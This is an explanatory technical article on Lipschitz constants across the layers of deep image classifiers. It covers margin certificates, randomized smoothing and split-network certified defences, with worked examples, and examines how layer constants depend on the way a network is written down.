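# Differences in Lipschitz constants between the layers of deep networks, and their use in certified defences

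## Lipschitz constants, certified radii and randomized smoothing

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how much the function can amplify a change in its input. It is the smallest number L such that a change of size d in the input changes the output by at most L times d. A deep neural network is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, each with its own Lipschitz constant. In trained networks these constants can differ widely. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) bases a defence against manipulated inputs on this observation. The defence keeps the Lipschitz constant of the first few layers small and adds random noise before the remaining layers.

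One proposal combines two older methods, one based on Lipschitz constants and the other on random noise (randomized smoothing). Both methods compute a certified radius for each of the classifier's predictions, and no change to the input smaller than that radius can change the prediction.

### Adversarial perturbations, and defences with and without proof

An image classifier reads an image as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made such classifiers fail on every picture they tried. They started from a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The changes they found were hard to see. They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum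 of the squared changes to the individual pixels. Researchers now call the altered images adversarial examples.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

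A perturbation of Euclidean length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

Many defences are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. A failed attack shows only that the defence resists that attack, and a stronger one may succeed. This has happened often. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that many defences accepted at a single 2018 conference were found to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

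A certified defence returns a prediction with a certified radius, a distance within which perturbations provably cannot change that prediction. The proof concerns only stability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate that it will stay wrong for nearby images. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be hard to fool even though there is no means of proving it, while a linear classifier can always be certified exactly, although the radius may be tiny.

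### Global and local constants, and the product bound

For a function f, the global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

L = sup ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all x ≠ y.

The local constant L(x, γ) is the largest such ratio between a fixed input x and any y within distance γ of x. Zhong and Tandon use this version. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) lets both points vary within the neighbourhood, so its constant is at least as large.

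A one-dimensional example shows how the local and global constants differ. The function f(t) = max(0, 10t) is flat to the left of zero and has slope 10 to the right, so its global constant is 10. Measured from t = −1 with γ = 0.5, the local constant is 0, because the function is flat throughout that range. With γ = 2, the range extends to t = 1, where f has risen to 10 over a distance of 2, so the local constant is 5. It approaches 10 as γ grows further. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) computes local bounds for layers of real networks, and these also increase with the size of the perturbation and approach the global value when perturbations are large.

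A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. Its global Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value of W. The vector b does not affect the constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The usual way to compute the spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length one. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Linear layers are separated by activation functions, most commonly the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1.

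Constants multiply along a chain. If the first function amplifies a change at most L₁ times and the second at most L₂ times, the two together amplify it at most L₁·L₂ times. For a whole network of such layers this gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The product bound takes little compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular one for large networks. But it can be far too high. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the other by 3. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9, but the two layers together multiply both coordinates by only 0.3. The bound is calculated as if every layer received its input in the direction it amplifies most, which need not be the case. It also doesn't account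 for ReLUs setting some coordinates to zero.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates how wide the gap can be. The paper uses constants computed layer by layer to obtain a bound of about 2,500 for the image classifier AlexNet and about 9.7 trillion for the much deeper GoogleNet. The largest ratios found by sampling were 0.0073 and 0.048, respectively. The true constants lie in between. The sampled ratios are probably much too low, because sampling easily misses the worst direction, as the contrast between random noise and adversarial changes has already suggested.

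No practical method closes this gap completely. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, which in effect rules out an efficient general method. Local bounds help somewhat. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) tracks which coordinates the ReLUs set to zero near a given input, and so obtains tighter bounds than the global ones, including for networks as large as AlexNet.

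### The margin certificate

A bound on L turns into a certified radius in a few lines. Let M be the margin at x, the top score minus the runner-up score. A perturbation δ moves the whole vector of scores by some vector v, and the length of v is at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, another class has to make up a deficit of at least M on the top class. A vector of a given length does this most efficiently when it splits its effect evenly, lowering the top score by ‖v‖/√2 and raising the rival score by the same amount. That closes the gap by √2·‖v‖, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. As long as this stays below M, the answer cannot change, so the certified radius is

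R = M / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. Suppose the top score is 5, the runner-up score is 2 and L = 3. Then the margin M is 3 and the certified radius R is 3/(1.414 × 3) ≈ 0.71. If the best available bound on L is 30, the certified radius falls to 0.07, even if the true constant is still 3. A local constant L(x, γ) can replace L, but the proof then covers only perturbations of length at most γ, so the certified radius is the smaller of γ and M/(√2·L(x, γ)).

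The margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula above its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its constant cannot exceed 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which implies a margin of only about 0.34.

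Training can make a large difference to both the network and the bound. On a small network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant, and the median certified radius was 0.012. They then trained with a modified loss that adds √2·c·L to every wrong score, so that the network does well only if its margin suffices for a radius of c. After this training the estimated excess was a factor of 1.42 and the median radius 1.02. For comparison, an attack on the ordinary network needed a median perturbation of 0.97. (Both factors are estimates, because the largest gradients the researchers could find stood in for the true constant.)

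### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz bound on the network. It turns any base classifier into a new one. To classify x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs each copy through the base classifier, and returns the class with the most votes. Earlier groups had proved guarantees for this construction, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

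Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class A on a noisy copy of x. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. If p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues derive the certified radius by finding the least favourable base classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, which may lower the probability of A. They show that, among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the drop is greatest for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to it, so the probability of A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since the base classifier could always have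 such a boundary, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

In practice p is unknown, and the certification procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of x through the base classifier and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, chosen so that it exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
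4. If the lower bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), using the lower bound for p. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because a class can win the first draw by chance, and estimating p from the same votes would then give too high a value.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies as A. The lower bound on p is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A lower bound of 0.9 would give a radius of 0.64, and a lower bound of 0.6 would give 0.13.

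Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so no input can receive a radius above roughly 3.8σ, however stable the classifier is. More samples help little, since a million unanimous votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

Certifying large radii therefore requires more noise, which destroys information. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of test images with σ = 0.25 but only 44% with σ = 1. Both figures depend on training the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not handle noise at all.

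Smoothing is closely related to the margin certificate. The noise ensures that the function taking x to Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier, even one with no Lipschitz bound of its own. This function equals zero where A has exactly half the votes, so an adversary must move x by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to get there, which is the same radius that smoothing certifies.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

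Researchers usually report two summary figures. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For example, if one of five images is misclassified and the others have radii of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9, certified accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.5 and 40% at ε = 1, and the ACR is 3.8/5 = 0.76.

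The ACR is convenient but can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cat" is right on a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set and gets the maximum radius of 3.8σ on every cat. Its ACR is therefore 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ grows. The ACR also gives more weight to inputs that are already easy. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds 0.38 to its radius, while raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on a borderline image adds 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had improved the ACR while making classifiers less robust on hard inputs. Gains in ACR therefore need checking against certified accuracy at several radii.

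### What each method requires

Once the bound on L is known, the margin certificate is deterministic and needs only one run of the network. Brau and colleagues warn that computing the bound by power iteration can make the certified radius too large, because the iteration approaches the spectral norm from below and stopping early gives too small a constant. Deeper networks pose a greater difficulty, since a good certificate needs a tight bound on the entire network and the product bound tends to loosen with every layer. With special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a radius of 0.029 for just over half of the test images on a 16-layer network.

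Smoothing works with any network of any size, but its certificate can fail with probability α. It is also slow, because each certificate requires 100,000 runs of the network. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Faster hardware would shorten these times without reducing the number of runs.

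Smoothing also treats the network as a black box, so it gains nothing from stable layers. Zhong and Tandon try to use that stability by splitting the network. They bound the Lipschitz constant of only the first few layers, where a tight bound is feasible, and apply smoothing to the rest. As support for this design, they cite measurements on three pretrained networks, in which the later layers often had larger Lipschitz constants.

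## What has been measured layer by layer in trained networks

Szegedy and colleagues published a list of layer constants for AlexNet in 2013, long before anyone proposed splitting a network. The list appeared in the paper that described adversarial examples. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sums at every position. The kernel moves a fixed number of pixels, the stride, at each step. A dense layer connects every input value to every output value. Both kinds are linear, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* later gave values for only the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet.

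| Layer of AlexNet | Kernel, stride | 2013 values | 2018 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11, 4 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, 1 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3, 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, 1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, 1 | 11 | 16.1 |
| Dense 1 | – | 3.12 | – |
| Dense 2 | – | 4 | – |
| Dense 3 | – | 4 | – |

The values in the 2013 column multiply to about 790,000, but no single value is alarming. The five convolutions contribute a factor of about 15,900 and the three dense layers a factor of 50. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the output much. They also noted that instability can begin in the first layer, because its bound is already above 1.

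Separately trained copies of the same design can differ a great deal. The first layer's constant is ten times larger in the 2013 column than in the 2018 one. Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 36 million for AlexNet, about 46 times the 2013 product, and put the difference down to different weights. (Part of such a difference can be a matter of units, because a layer's constant depends on how the network is written down.)

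### Do the constants rise with depth?

The first layer has the smallest constant in both copies of AlexNet, and the constants broadly rise through the convolutional layers. In the 2013 values, the three dense layers have smaller constants than convolutional layers 2 to 5, so the average is 5.5 over the last four layers, compared with 6.8 over the first four. The 2018 measurement shows only the rise because it stops before the dense layers.

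GoogleNet's Lipschitz constants show no clear rise with depth. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* lists 21 constants for it, between 2.2 and 7.6, and the first ten have nearly the same average as the last ten (4.4 and 4.5). The constants depend far more on the kind of layer. Most of GoogleNet consists of modules that first reduce the number of channels and then apply convolutions of several sizes in parallel. The constants range from 2.2 to 3.8 for the nine reduction stages and from 5.1 to 7.6 for the nine convolution stages. The first layer's constant, 5.9, is the sixth largest in the network.

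Zhong and Tandon plot the constant of each affine layer (a linear layer with its added vector) in six pretrained networks. The main text covers VGG16, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, three standard image classifiers, and an appendix adds AlexNet, ResNet34 and a small network with four convolutional and three dense layers. They report that the constants vary widely and that the later half of a network "quite often" has the larger ones. They give only curves, without tables of values or repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much the curves would change if the same networks were trained again. They count AlexNet among the networks with larger constants in the later half, which contradicts the 2013 values.

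There is good evidence that Lipschitz constants differ between layers, but the evidence that later layers have larger ones is mixed. Even where the early layers have the smaller constants, a first part taken from an ordinary network would have a poor bound, because the product over the first three layers is 193 for the 2013 copy of AlexNet, 12 for the 2018 copy and 61 for GoogleNet. Zhong and Tandon instead train the first part so that its local constant is typically below 1.

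### What the constants of single layers leave out

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much of the product bound's excess comes from misalignment between layers. The ReLU between two layers can only keep or zero each coordinate, so it can do little to align the first layer's direction of largest output with the direction that the second layer amplifies most. If these two directions are random in a high-dimensional space, even the best choice of coordinates to keep passes on only 1/π of the length. If each layer also has one dominant direction, the product bound is too high by a factor of π for each activation layer, or about 97 for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them.

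They also compared the product bound with the true constant on networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid search can estimate the constant closely. From four layers to ten, the bound grew almost six-hundredfold, from 33 to 19,248, while the grid search estimate grew less than threefold, from 6.6 to 17.1.

The ReLUs also reduce the amplification. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* tests this by removing them from AlexNet and GoogleNet and again measuring the ratio of output change to input change for random pairs of ImageNet images. Without ReLUs, the largest ratio was about 12 times higher in AlexNet and about 23,000 times higher in GoogleNet.

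The most systematic measurements concern whole networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracked an upper and a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant through training. The upper bound is the product bound. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm, over the training examples, of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives). At each example, this norm is the local Lipschitz constant for vanishingly small perturbations. In a dense network with hidden layers of width 256, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. At a width of 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Most of the amplification in these networks therefore arises during training, and the constants at the start are a poor guide to those at the end.

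For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. A factor of 3.5 at each of the 50 layers is enough to produce this, so no single layer has to be extreme. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the network's real behaviour on data. On a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389, while the largest value among a million densely sampled points was 144. They also took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18 and blended them with one another. The norms at these blends were less than twice those at ordinary training images. These results are good evidence about typical data, but they don't rule out a larger norm at some nearby point, so a lower bound cannot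 support a certificate.

The usual attention layer in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other and so its slope grows with the size of the input. Khromov and Singh could give only lower bounds for a vision transformer, computed on 50,000 ImageNet images. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) accordingly treats self-attention separately from ordinary layers. A table like the one for AlexNet could include a constant for every layer of a transformer only if the inputs were limited.

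All these networks were trained in the ordinary way. Delattre and colleagues report that classifiers trained with noise, as smoothing requires, naturally develop local Lipschitz properties. Constants measured on a network trained on clean images may therefore not apply to the noise-trained network that a certified defence would use.

### Differences between inputs

Local constants also vary from image to image. Zhong and Tandon plot local bounds over the first four layers of VGG16 for three random CIFAR-10 images, then the distribution over the whole test set. They do the same for AlexNet. In both networks, the bounds differ considerably between images. Because of this variation and the differences between layers, they argue for bounding the first part of the network separately at each input.

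*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* measures AlexNet's convolutional layers taken together. For each of 500 ImageNet images, it deletes the matrix rows and columns that belong to switched-off units, multiplies the remaining matrices and takes the largest singular value of the product. The results ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6, and the largest were about 1,700 times smaller than the product bound of 2,510. Fifty images of a single class, the tench (a fish), covered the same range as images of all classes, so the variation does not come mainly from the subject of the picture. Fifty images of Gaussian noise gave much smaller values that lay close together.

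These values hold only for extremely small perturbations. Along an image's most amplified direction, the ratio of output change to input change fell as the perturbation grew, because larger perturbations reached regions where different units are active. A certificate requires the largest amplification in any direction at any point within its radius, so a value measured only at the image is not enough.

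The bounds plotted by Zhong and Tandon cover a whole neighbourhood, but they are upper bounds on the local constant, so an image can have a high value either because the network is sensitive there or because the bound is loose. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* shows one way to limit this uncertainty. For each of four layers in a network for handwritten digits, the paper computes an upper bound and finds a lower bound by random sampling. The true value lies between them at every perturbation size. The trends were similar for real and random images.

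### Worst-case amplification and the average response to noise

Random noise almost never points in the direction that a layer amplifies most, so the layer's average response to noise can be far smaller than its Lipschitz constant.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured this average response in a trained VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16 that classified 92% of held-out CIFAR-10 images correctly. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, making the noise 10% as long as the input. At each later layer, they divided the length of the resulting error by the length of the undisturbed signal. They repeated this for different starting layers and found that the relative error shrank rapidly as the noise moved up through the network.

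Later layers often have large Lipschitz constants, but a layer with a large constant can still shrink random noise relative to the signal. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 10. Random noise spreads evenly over the 100 directions, so only about a tenth of its length lies along the one direction that the layer amplifies, and the noise leaves the layer about as long as it entered. A signal in the amplified direction becomes ten times longer, so noise that was 10% as long as the signal before the layer is about 1% as long afterwards. An adversary would put the whole perturbation into the amplified direction, where it would grow as much as the signal and remain at 10%.

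In general, the average response depends on the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. For noise spread evenly over n input coordinates, the typical amplification (the root mean square) is ‖M‖_F/√n, whereas the worst case is the largest singular value alone. Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a matrix M at an input x as the expected squared relative error when each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation ‖x‖. They prove that it equals

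‖M‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

The sensitivity depends on the input x as well as the matrix. In the example, it is about 1 for an input in the amplified direction and about 10,000 for one in any of the other directions. A layer therefore resists noise well if the signals that reach it lie along its large singular directions. A large Lipschitz constant can be a sign of such a layer, since low sensitivity is only possible if a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

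Training appears to produce this alignment. Arora and colleagues found that individual layers of a trained VGG-19 were much more resistant to noise than those of a randomly initialized one, especially from the eighth layer on. They then trained one AlexNet on correct CIFAR-10 labels and another on randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the signals were better aligned with the layers in the network trained on correct labels.

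The distinction matters for a split network. An adversary chooses the perturbation that enters the first part, so only the worst-case constant is relevant there. The second part receives random noise, and the size of the certificate depends on how often that part still returns the right class. The large constants that Zhong and Tandon found in later layers do not show whether those layers handle noise well or badly.

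The VGG-19 experiment tells us little about smoothing, for two reasons. First, relative error can fall because the signal grows, even if the noise does not shrink. Second, the noise was only a tenth as long as the signal. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, the same as an image whose pixel values are all 0.5. Resistance to the experiment's noise is therefore a much weaker property than resistance to noise at that level.

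*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an experiment on AlexNet that moved each of 50 images in the direction that the whole network amplified most for that image, until the predicted class changed. This typically took a change of about 1% of the image's norm. Steps of similar size in most of 1,000 random directions were less effective at changing the class.

### Sensitivity to a layer's weights

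Layers also differ in how much the network depends on their exact weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer propose two tests for a trained network, neither of which involves retraining. The re-initialization test resets one layer's weights to their values at the start of training or at a later checkpoint, and leaves all other layers unchanged. The re-randomization test replaces the layer's weights with random ones. They call a layer ambient if accuracy hardly drops and critical otherwise.

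*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarizes findings on common convolutional classifiers. The weights of the later layers tended to change a lot during training, yet these layers could often be reset to an early checkpoint, or even to their initial values, without much harm.

This test changes the weights and keeps the input fixed, while a Lipschitz constant describes the effect of changing the input with the weights fixed. Later layers can therefore be stable in this test and still have the large constants measured there, since neither property implies the other. Multiplying all the weights of a final layer without a bias by 100 makes its Lipschitz constant 100 times larger, but halving every weight would still halve every score and leave every prediction unchanged. A layer that only reorders its inputs has a constant of exactly 1, yet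 replacing that order with a random one would ruin the network.

### Choices that change the measured constant

Two people can measure the Lipschitz constant of the same layer and get different values, because there are several reasonable ways to define what the layer includes.

The simplest way to estimate a convolution's spectral norm uses only the kernel. With c input channels and d output channels, a 3 × 3 kernel can be reshaped into a matrix with d rows and 9c columns, which is small enough to compute its spectral norm directly. This matrix describes the convolution's effect on a single patch of the image. Because the patches overlap, each pixel can belong to as many as nine of them, and the norm of the full convolution can be up to three times larger. For a k × k kernel with stride s, the largest possible factor is k/s, rounded up to a whole number.

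Blurring gives the extreme case. Suppose a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, all equal to 1/9. The reshaped kernel is a list of these nine numbers, and its norm is 1/3. But the blur leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged away from the edges, and the norm of the full convolution is 1 (slightly less if the image has a border of zeros).

Using the reshaped kernel to estimate a convolution's Lipschitz constant could by itself create a trend with depth. In AlexNet, it can understate the constant by up to a factor of 5 for the second layer and up to 3 for the other convolutions. Dense layers have no overlapping patches, so their values are unaffected, and the later layers would look larger by comparison.

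The 2013 and 2018 values for AlexNet are both for the full convolution. They come from Fourier transforms, which break the convolution down into one small matrix for each spatial frequency. The largest norm among these matrices is the norm of the whole convolution. Scaman and Virmaux use power iteration without writing the matrix out. They note that multiplying a vector by W and then by the transpose of W gives the gradient of half the squared length of the output (leaving out the added vector), which standard software computes automatically. The size of the image and the treatment of its edges also affect the result. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) deals separately with zero borders, wrap-around borders, larger strides, and estimates made at a smaller image size.

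The measured constants also depend on how batch normalization is counted. Many networks place this step after each convolution. Once training is over, it multiplies every channel by a fixed number and adds another, so it too is a linear layer. Suppose a convolution amplifies one channel by 4 and a second by 1, and the normalization then multiplies the first by 0.25 and the second by 3. Leaving the normalization out gives a constant of 4. Counting it as a separate layer gives constants of 4 and 3, with a product of 12. Folding it into the convolution gives amplifications of 1 and 3, and so a constant of 3, which is exact for the two steps together. ResNet18 and ResNet34 both contain batch normalization, so their curves in Zhong and Tandon's figures depend on this choice.

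A residual block in a ResNet computes x + F(x), where the branch F usually consists of two or three convolutions and the skip connection carries x past them unchanged. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant of L, the block has a constant of at most 1 + L. The algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux follows the same rule and adds up the contributions of all paths that meet at a point. If L is 0.1, the block passes on between 0.9 and 1.1 times the length of any perturbation, even though the branch alone passes on at most a tenth. The block can also have a smaller constant than its branch. For example, F(x) = −x has a constant of 1, but the block outputs zero for every input.

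These errors build up over the eight residual blocks of ResNet18. If every branch had a constant of 0.5 and every skip connection were plain, multiplying the branch constants would give about 0.004, but the valid bound would be 1.5⁸, or about 26. VGG16 has no skip connections, so multiplying its layers' constants gives a valid bound.

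## Why a layer's constant depends on how the network is written down

Any ReLU network can be rewritten with different weights so that it computes the same function but its layers have different Lipschitz constants. A profile like the one for AlexNet therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent versions training produced.

### Moving a factor from one layer to the next

For every c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Take two consecutive layers with a ReLU between them:

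f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Multiplying W₁ and b₁ by some c > 0 multiplies the output of the ReLU by c. Dividing W₂ by c and leaving b₂ unchanged then restores the original f(x) for every x. However, the first layer's constant changes from ‖W₁‖ to c‖W₁‖, and the second layer's from ‖W₂‖ to ‖W₂‖/c.

Suppose the two norms are 2 and 8. Rescaling with c = 4 changes them to 8 and 2. With one unit, for example, 8·ReLU(2x + 1) becomes 2·ReLU(8x + 4), and both equal 24 at x = 1. The later layer appears four times as sensitive as the earlier one in the first version and a quarter as sensitive in the second, although the product bound is 16 in both.

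*Minimum sharpness* (2021) gives the general rule for networks without biases. Each layer's weights can be multiplied by their own positive factor without changing the function, as long as the factors multiply to 1. (With biases, each bias must be multiplied by the product of all factors up to and including its own layer.) The layers' constants can therefore take any positive values with the same product. For example, an eight-layer ReLU network with the constants measured on AlexNet in 2013 could be rewritten with those constants in reverse order, or with a constant of about 5.5 in every layer.

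*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of rescaling to challenge the popular hypothesis that networks do well on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. The paper proved that rescaling can make the curvature at such a minimum as large as one likes, unless it is exactly zero, without changing the function. Curvature alone therefore cannot explain how well the function performs. The same objection applies to explaining a network's robustness by the constants of its single layers.

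Engineers rescale trained networks to prepare them for 8-bit arithmetic. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen et al., 2019) does this to MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, using a separate factor for each channel. At full precision, the network's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.70% before and after rescaling. At 8 bits, rescaling raised its accuracy from 0.11% to 69.91%. How the network is written down therefore greatly affects rounding errors, but not how the network would respond to its input without rounding.

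*Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022) shows how to apply the procedure to a pretrained ResNet18 with one function call. ResNet18 is among the networks whose layer constants Zhong and Tandon plot, and running this call first would generally produce a different curve. (The call also folds in the batch normalization and shifts some large biases.)

Skip connections limit how layers can be rescaled. Multiplying only the output of a residual block's branch by c would change its sum with the skip connection. Nagel and colleagues therefore rescale only between layers inside the same block. Rescaling across a block's boundary would require applying the factor to the skip connection and to every branch that feeds into it.

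### Layers followed by batch normalization

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the channel by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Multiplying the preceding convolution's weights and bias by a positive factor c also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by c, so the output stays the same. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that the next layer therefore does not have to compensate. In practice the output changes very slightly, because standard software adds a tiny constant to the variance. A trained network uses a stored mean and standard deviation, which must also be multiplied by c.

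Suppose a convolution amplifies a channel by 4, the stored standard deviation is 2 and γ is 1. The normalization then multiplies the channel by 0.5, so the two steps together amplify it by 2. Multiplying the convolution's weights by c = 10 raises its amplification to 40 and the stored standard deviation to 20. The normalization then multiplies the channel by 0.05, and the combined amplification is still 2. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that the scale of such weights "no longer means anything to the function".

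Training settings largely determine the scale of a normalized convolution's weights. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) notes that the weights tend to grow throughout training unless a penalty limits them, and that this penalty strongly affects their scale. A convolution's constant, measured without its normalization, may therefore reflect the strength of the penalty and the length of training more than any sensitivity to the input. Folding the normalization into the convolution removes this ambiguity. However, because a ReLU lies between the two layers, we can still multiply γ and β by a positive c and divide the next layer's weights by c without changing the network's output.

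### Rescaling a split network

Let f₁ be the first part of a split network, with Lipschitz constant L, and f₂ the second part. The noise δ has standard deviation σ, and the network takes a majority vote over many values of f₂(f₁(x) + δ). Now multiply the output of the first part by c, let the second part divide its input by c, and multiply the noise by c. The second part computes

f₂((c·f₁(x) + cδ)/c) = f₂(f₁(x) + δ),

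so every vote is the same as before. The certificate divides the smoothing radius at the split point, σΦ⁻¹(p), by the constant of the first part. After rescaling it is cσΦ⁻¹(p)/(cL), and the c cancels. Local constants make no difference to this, since L(x, γ) also grows by a factor of c for every γ.

For example, let L = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9. The certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28/0.5 = 0.64. With c = 10, the first part's constant becomes 5 and the noise's standard deviation becomes 2.5, so the radius is still 0.64.

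A first part with a constant below 1 therefore does not in itself increase the certified radius. The radius is (σ/L)·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, which depends on how well the second part classifies under the noise. The ratio σ/L, which is 0.5 in both versions, is the effective input noise. Ordinary smoothing of the input at that noise level would certify the same radius from the same vote share.

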